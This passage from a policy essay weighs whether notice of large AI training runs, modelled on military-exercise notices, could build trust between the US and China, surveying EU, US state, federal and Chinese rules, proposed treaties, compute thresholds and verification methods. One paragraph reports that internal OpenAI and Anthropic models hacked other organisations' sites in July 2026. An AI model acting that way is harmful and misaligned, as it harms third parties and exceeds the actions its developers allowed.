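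Because companies reserve computing power long before they train, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. A notice can therefore arrive before training begins. But a company that made its estimate the day before starting could use most of the two weeks allowed and notify when a 42-day run was almost a third complete. The notice should state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company calculated it. The guidelines do not call for the start date, the data centre or the purpose of the model, although a notice of a military exercise must give the equivalent of all three.

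The guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%. If a company honestly expects to use 9 × 10^24 operations but ends up using 1.17 × 10^25, its estimate is still acceptable. It must keep track of its actual use, though, and notify the European Commission if it passes the threshold. A company can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not legally binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

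The duty applies to any model a company places on the EU market, wherever the company trains it, so American and Chinese developers may have to notify Brussels. According to the FAQ, the duty can also cover models that a company uses only internally, if they are essential to a service it sells or affect the rights of people in the EU. But the Act does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so even if the Commission shared every notice, a rival worried about a secret military model would learn nothing about it.

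Companies have had to comply with the rules since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office says it prefers to begin with technical talks with companies. However, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

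Providers of these models must also report serious incidents. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this duty covered an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but might not cover future incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

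The EU's compute threshold dates from 2023, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not promised one. A fixed threshold of 9,000 troops covered fewer and fewer military exercises as armies shrank, whereas a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Regulators would therefore get more notices, but each would be less useful for deciding which models to watch.

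### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A company can come under the law on the day it starts a run, but it does not have to announce the run to anyone.

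Instead, the developer must publish a report on each new model upon release. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries are the part of the law most likely to reveal a powerful model before its release, though only after the company has trained it and assessed the danger.

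New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to the Californian law, especially after amendments. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027, but does not require notice before training either.

### The American framework of June 2026

President Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release their most advanced models widely (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). The order is mainly concerned with cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring a licence or clearance.

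Under the 2023 American order, the government would have learned that a company planned to train a model, while the 2026 order may let officials examine a model that already exists. Examining the model gives them better evidence of what it can do, since compute is only a rough guide to ability. But they have less time to prepare, and they may never hear about a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

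Levi and colleagues think the framework could also become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight of how companies develop AI models.

### China's rules

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also set rules for training data, such as lawful sources and respect for intellectual property. But they exempt research and development of AI that a company does not offer to the public in China, and they set no compute threshold.

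A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a very large model for internal use without filing anything under these measures. Chinese officials may well know about such runs anyway, because the state funds many data centres and has close ties with the main companies. If so, they learn through channels that foreign governments cannot see and that would be hard to write into an agreement.

The table brings together the duties and frameworks.

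| Rule | Who tells whom | When | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 | Companies tell the federal government | During or before training | 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal, 2024 | Companies tell the Commerce Department | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | 10^26 operations | Never finalised |
| EU AI Act | Companies tell the European Commission | Within two weeks of knowing they will pass the threshold | 10^25 operations | In force and enforceable |
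| California, SB 53 | Companies tell a state office | Within 15 days of an incident | 10^26 operations | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Companies tell a state office | Within 72 hours of an incident | 10^26 operations | Due to start in January 2027 |
| US order, 2026 | Companies give the federal government access | Before wide release | "Covered frontier models" | Voluntary |
| China, 2023 measures | Companies tell Chinese authorities | Around public launch | None based on compute | In force |

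### Proposals for notice between states

Researchers have proposed confidence-building measures for AI since at least the start of the decade, but the early proposals were mostly about weapons. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre drew on Cold War agreements in *AI and International Stability*, published in January 2021 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their most developed idea was an agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement meant to stop American and Soviet ships and aircraft from provoking each other at sea. They also suggested that states could mark their autonomous systems, keep them out of certain areas, share information about how they test them, and promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. These measures deal with a drone or ship that behaves unpredictably in a crisis, and none of them requires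 a state to announce that it is training a model.

By 2023 the focus had moved to general-purpose models. Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues published *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) after a workshop that OpenAI held with a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. They listed six measures:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing information about incidents
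- published descriptions of models, including their limits and test results
- labels or watermarks that show where content came from
- joint testing and simulated crises
- sharing data sets and methods of evaluation

Private companies could carry out several of these measures without a treaty, which was an advantage when relations between Washington and Beijing were poor. However, the descriptions come out when a company releases a model, and the incident reports come after something has gone wrong, so a government would learn little from either about a rival's next model before training began.

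The proposal that does require notice before training also sets by far the strictest limits. In November 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations. Members would notify the coalition's technical body before starting a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and would accept monitoring. They would also keep all but small groups of AI chips in registered facilities, where inspectors could check their use.

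The run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations would be 36 times the draft's limit, so notice would apply only to runs much smaller than those behind leading models. Notice would help inspectors enforce the limit, which makes the draft closer to an arms control treaty than to the Vienna Document. The drafters rely heavily on verification because they accept that the two main parties would not trust each other. They also ask for much more than either government has shown any sign of accepting.

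Governments have so far agreed on much less. On 2 September 2026 the G20, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, adopted *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which begins with AI's promise for industry and economic growth. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that every member backed it. It also describes a post from that week, on an account affiliated with Chinese state television, accusing the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI. If Chinese officials share that view, they may see an American request for notice of training runs as another attempt to hold China back.

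Britain wants the next G20 accord to deal with AI safety. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

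The announcement mentions neither notice before training nor limits on training. This is a noticeable gap because Burnham's main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction. Such a system could become dangerous inside a company before there was a release to examine or an incident to report. Britain's AI Security Institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Incident reports are easier to agree on, however, because they deal with failures that every government wants to avoid, and a company can file one without revealing what it plans to build next.

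| Proposal | Notice before training | Incident reports | Limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | No | Rules for incidents between autonomous military systems | No, but limits on some military uses |
| Shoker and colleagues, 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, from 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Not a main term | Ban above 10^24 operations |
| Manchester Compact, 2026 | Not in the announcement | Yes, from developers | Not in the announcement |

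Under the Vienna Document, governments can generally go ahead with a military exercise as long as they announce it. None of these proposals would apply the same rule to rival governments' large training runs. The terms of the Manchester Compact may still change. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Uuk reports that Brussels is also considering a global agreement on AI now that the American midterm elections are over.

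## Whether notice of AI training runs could do the same work

A government that receives notice of a military exercise soon learns whether the notice was honest, because it can see whether the troops leave on the announced date. Russian forces in Belarus stayed past theirs in February 2022. A training run offers no such test, because it produces a file of parameters that looks much the same whether the model is disappointing or far ahead of every rival. Even the developer may need weeks of testing to find out which. The file also remains after the run ends, so the developer can copy it, train it further and put it to uses nobody had in mind when the run began.

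Honest notice of an exercise also gives neighbours a harmless explanation for what their satellites detect. A rival who suspects that a very large training run is an attempt to build the most capable model yet is usually right, and honest notice confirms the suspicion. Whether notice could still reassure the rival depends on what the rival fears.

### A sudden lead, an unsafe model and military use

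Suppose an American company announces a training run of 10^27 operations that will start on 1 March and end in June. Officials in Beijing, who fear that the United States will suddenly pull ahead, now know roughly when to expect a new model and how much computing power will go into it, but not how good it will be. Unless they had expected something larger, they will be at least as worried as before.

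Notice helps more when governments are more afraid than the facts justify. A government guessing at a secret training programme could overestimate it as badly as foreign officials overestimated Zapad-2017, and might start a crash programme of its own in response.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposes that before training a model, companies share the expected start and end dates, the compute, the location and size of the computing cluster, the model's expected abilities and the plans for testing it. Belfield writes that governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post, and that a government caught unprepared might overreact. But he proposes notifying the public and the company's home government, so a rival government would see only what was public.

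Each government fears an unsafe model from its own companies as well as the other side's, so the sender has its own reason to give notice, as with missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Belfield expects that evaluators would use the warning to reserve staff and time for testing. However, nobody knows before training whether something will go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, both companies paused training on their new models and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. A foreign government could not have learned of the hacking from the start dates of those runs.

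Washington and Beijing have so far chosen to warn each other about incidents. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his government had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Within a week the two governments had agreed to set up a channel (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Bessent described a wider dialogue that would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and include an exchange of methods for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not mention notice of planned training runs. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out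 that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Notice of training runs does least to address fears about military use, because the same general-purpose model can draft advertisements or help to plan air strikes, and its developer may not know at the start of training which customers will buy it. Presidents Trump and Xi addressed these fears more directly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That promise applies however much compute was used to train a model. But, like the declarations the Soviet Union favoured at Stockholm, it is hard to check before a war begins.

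### Compute as a unit of count

Training compute is a rougher guide to what a model can do than the number of troops in the field is to what an army can do, partly because developers keep finding methods that need less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about a factor of three a year, with a range from two to six. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well below a notice threshold of 10^26.

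Developers also improve models after the long first stage of training on text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and software adjusts it according to the results. This stage can greatly improve performance with relatively little compute, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). A finished model can also use more compute on each answer, which is called scaling up inference.

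Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that enough computing power during inference might make a model below the threshold as capable as one above it. He notes that many of the techniques for using computing power this way stopped helping beyond a certain point. As a possible fix, he suggests keeping 10^26 operations as the main threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from extra inference.

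A lower threshold would cover many more developers, but nobody is sure how many. Epoch AI warns that the true number of published models well below the leading ones could easily be four times its projections. Internal models would add to that number.

Compute is still useful despite these limits. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing compute thresholds attached any duty to inference, but it still regarded training compute as a useful first screen for finding models that deserve a closer look. A notice needs to do little more than that. Notices would mislead governments that treated the absence of one as proof that a rival had gained nothing.

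Notice of large training runs could miss models built by distillation. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers may never need a run large enough to require notice. In April 2026 the White House accused foreign entities, principally Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Reuters, *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*, 2026). If the accusation is right, Chinese notices would leave out much of what Washington fears from Chinese AI.

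Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as one run. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model, then 2 × 10^25 on each of two later rounds of reinforcement learning. No stage reaches 10^26, but together they total 1.1 × 10^26. The phrase "single activity" left the same problem open for exercises. The European and Californian AI rules already handle it better, by including later fine-tuning in a model's total. Whether one stage builds on another is a firmer test than whether two divisions share a commander, because each later stage has to start from the parameters that the earlier one produced. But outsiders cannot see where a model's parameters came from, just as they cannot see which headquarters gives the orders.

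Even an accurate count of everything that went into a released model leaves out most of a company's work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on computing for research and development with their spending on the final runs behind their models.

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
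|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, a year to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, a year to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often, so the final runs probably made up a somewhat higher share of the computing operations. But a rival looking for early signs of a breakthrough may learn more from the experiments than from the final run, and the experiments could all be too small to require notice.

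### A run shorter than the notice period

A simple calculation shows how quickly a developer can pass a threshold. Take 100,000 chips that each perform an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip:

100,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The run would take less than the 42 days' notice that European armies give. The figure of 100,000 chips is also already out of date. It matches the largest AI data centre of September 2024, Colossus 1 in Memphis, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since. The table repeats the calculation for two current sites, using the size estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Huawei Horinger*. The last column uses the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026.

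| Site | Size in H100 chips or their equivalent | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 5 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 29 days | 145 days |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia, 2026 | 81,000 | 36 days | 179 days |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, 2026 | 1,112,000 | 2.6 days | 13 days |

These times are optimistic because they are calculated for a single run that uses the whole site, with chips that work together efficiently. Three companies use Colossus 2. Denain and Wu assume that Chinese developers reach only 15% to 35% of their chips' top speed in the main stage of training. At 15%, Colossus 2 would need a week for 10^26 operations. Reinforcement learning is even less efficient, and at 5% the site would need three weeks.

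A training run that lasts less than 42 days can still be announced 42 days ahead, just as a week-long exercise like Zapad-2017 can, because the notice period comes before the event. Companies plan large runs long in advance, as Belfield points out, so this much notice is possible. But a short run leaves a rival less time to react when there has been no notice. Suppose the Vienna Document's time limits applied, and a government asked for an inspection the moment an undeclared run began at Colossus 2. Its inspectors would enter the country 36 hours later, with about a day of the run left. If the government first waited the full 48 hours for an answer to a question, the run would be nearly finished when the answer arrived.

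Developers usually use new chips to train larger models, though, rather than to finish small runs early. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and that runs become uneconomic beyond about nine months. A run using all of Colossus 2 for 42 days would take about 1.6 × 10^27 operations. If notice were due only for runs of that size, governments would have time to ask about a run they hadn't been notified of.

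But they couldn't leave the threshold there. They would have to raise it by a factor of about 3.3 a year, about as fast as the largest data centres grow, to keep notifiable runs this long, but lower it by a factor of about three a year to keep covering models of the same ability, so no single threshold can do both. European states had an easier task with troops and still left their main thresholds unchanged after 1994.

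The delay would also favour the United States. Washington would have more than a month to notice an undeclared run of 10^26 operations at Horinger and ask about it, while Beijing would have less than three days if the same run took place at Colossus 2. China has other sites, but the country with less computing power needs advance notice more, much as a small country does when its neighbour has a large army.

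### What inspectors could see

The largest data centres are very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest, in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Such sites need so much cooling equipment that it extends around the buildings or over their roofs, where analysts can count the fans in satellite images.

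Analysts judged that a building at Horinger had begun operating in May 2026 because cars were parked outside and coloured streaks in the images showed fans turning. They estimated the chips inside from the cooling equipment, company statements and the supply of Huawei chips. In November they cut their estimate for the site from 89,000 H100 equivalents to 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. An error of a tenth would matter little if two governments exchanged yearly lists of their data centres and chips, as European states do with brigades and tanks. A state that left out a whole site would run a real risk of being found out.

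Satellites are much less useful for checking a notice of a particular run, because turning fans show that a data centre is operating but not what it is computing. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could carry out 23 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. Satellite images could not distinguish these from a single run, or from many people using a chatbot. This is a serious difference from military exercises. A missing notice of an exercise is informative when a neighbour has already found the troops by other means, but satellites cannot find a training run in the same way.

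A visit wouldn't solve the problem either. Foreign officers at an exercise can watch tanks practise an attack, but foreign engineers in a data centre would need records or instruments to learn what the chips are doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared work is what the developer says it is, and that there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent verification methods.

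| Method | How it would work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Records kept on chips | Security features log traces of what each chip does | Unsolved technical problems, and chips from suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network monitors | Devices that both sides have examined read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the measured activity with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate, trusted computers |
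| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report undeclared work | Uncertain effect, depending on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Uncertain effect if staff can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own sources | More adversarial, and hard for other states to check |

Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme. The three methods that rely on people could begin with fairly little preparation. According to Baker and colleagues, people will probably still be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. The paper covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, and inspectors would have less time than that at the faster sites.

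*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that monitors can currently tell training from ordinary use by the pattern of a chip's work, but the two may become more alike as developers mix them. One of the more ambitious monitoring designs is still at an early stage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how a state could confirm that known chips are not being used for a large run. It uses compute thresholds as a stand-in because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to define a better rule. Inspectors could therefore confirm the exact number of operations and still not know whether the model was dangerous.

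Much of this research concerns limits or bans, such as those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which need very good verification because one hidden run could defeat them. A notice rule could work with less reliable verification. An inspector who cannot prove what a data centre did last month may still find a discrepancy large enough to justify a question. Finding grounds for a question was often the only purpose of the European inspections.

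### Arguments for giving notice

Supporters of talks between Washington and Beijing emphasise routine, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) do in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* finds that earlier dialogues lasted when meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both governments saw some use in them. A short quarterly notice would fit that description. It would also give officials who hardly know each other something ordinary to discuss, since a compute estimate is easier to ask about than a suspected secret programme.

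The two governments can develop a habit of regular contact without the notices, however. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods would bring the same officials together without requiring either side to reveal its plans. Brookings, another Washington think tank, recommends frequent contact between technical experts and would leave any talk of red lines or limits on releases until some trust has returned. Routine contact also has a limited effect on a government that has made up its mind. Russia and Ukraine had exchanged military data and inspectors for decades before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

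A second benefit would be that a missing notice raises suspicion. Baker and colleagues observe that in nuclear non-proliferation, other states can presume that a country which refuses to cooperate with inspectors is hiding a violation. This reasoning may suit AI better than it suits armies. A missing notice is suspicious only if harmless omissions are rare, and there are far fewer companies training at the largest scale than brigade commanders in Europe who might forget to file a notice or understate their troop numbers.

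The weak point is still that somebody must discover the undeclared run and respond sensibly. A neighbour can respond to an unannounced exercise by putting its own troops on alert, then stand them down a week later. But the obvious response to an unannounced training run is a bigger run, which has lasting results even if the alarm was false. An agreement would therefore need a question-and-answer procedure at least as much as it needed the notices. Governments would have to use the procedure before the run ended, since after that the model would already be finished.

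Belfield argues that notice would also be cheap, because a company about to spend a fortune on a run already knows its dates, location and compute, and writing them down would add only a tiny fraction to the total. This is convincing about paperwork, but it barely addresses the larger cost, which is the value of the information to competitors.

### Arguments against it

A notice might speed up the competition it was meant to calm. Belfield accepts that companies may fear rivals will change their plans to beat an announced date, and governments could be tempted to do the same. Sedensky reports that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up. An official who shares that view could see a Chinese notice of a very large run as a reason to approve an even larger American one. Holst's worry about exercises also applies here, since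 a government could announce an enormous run simply to intimidate others, whether or not it had the chips.

Secrecy can also drive a race, if each side assumes the worst about the other. Companies already advertise their new data centres, so a notice would add less to the pressure than it might seem. In 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development, and OpenAI's chief scientist also supported coordinating to slow it down when needed. Companies could hardly coordinate in these ways without knowing something about one another's training. Negotiators could reduce the temptation to race by leaving the end date and the model's expected abilities out of the notice, but these are what a worried rival most wants to know. No two rivals have ever exchanged such notices, so there is no experience to show whether they would do more to encourage a race or to restrain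 it.

A more concrete objection is that notices would reveal secrets. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value AI talks for what they reveal about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials can read this too. A truthful Chinese notice would help Washington judge the effectiveness of its restrictions on advanced chips, which the Commerce Department moved to tighten as recently as November 2026. Chinese intelligence would learn from an American notice which data centre to attack and when.

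A notice of training could partly protect secrets by giving only a country, a quarter of the year and a broad range of compute, much as the agreement on missile launches lets each side describe a submarine's launch area very broadly. Belfield adds that outsiders will increasingly be able to guess where the largest runs take place, because a one-gigawatt site makes little economic sense for anything else. The home government could keep details of security to itself. But broad notices would be much harder to check, and inspections would put the secrets at risk again. Baker and colleagues hope that instruments can confirm what a developer says without showing inspectors the model, its data or its code, but this depends on the technical methods that are furthest from ready.

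Notice could also give cover to harmful work. A laboratory that wanted a model for cyberattacks could announce it as a general assistant, truthfully state its compute and dates, and add the dangerous training later. Officials who had the notice on file might then look less closely. An army can also use an announced exercise to hide preparations for an invasion, but it must eventually move its tanks in a direction that satellites can see, while a laboratory can change a model's purpose without moving anything.

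An agreement could at least state that giving notice does not imply approval, and that a government may ask about a model after training as well as before. Tests of the finished model would be better evidence of what it can do than anything its developer wrote at the start, and Washington and Beijing already plan to compare their testing methods. Belfield suggests a modest check on the notice itself. The compute, data, duration and expected ability should roughly fit together for a given training method, so a government that received all four could ask about figures that don't. This would require a fairly detailed notice, which a rival is less likely to receive than anyone else.
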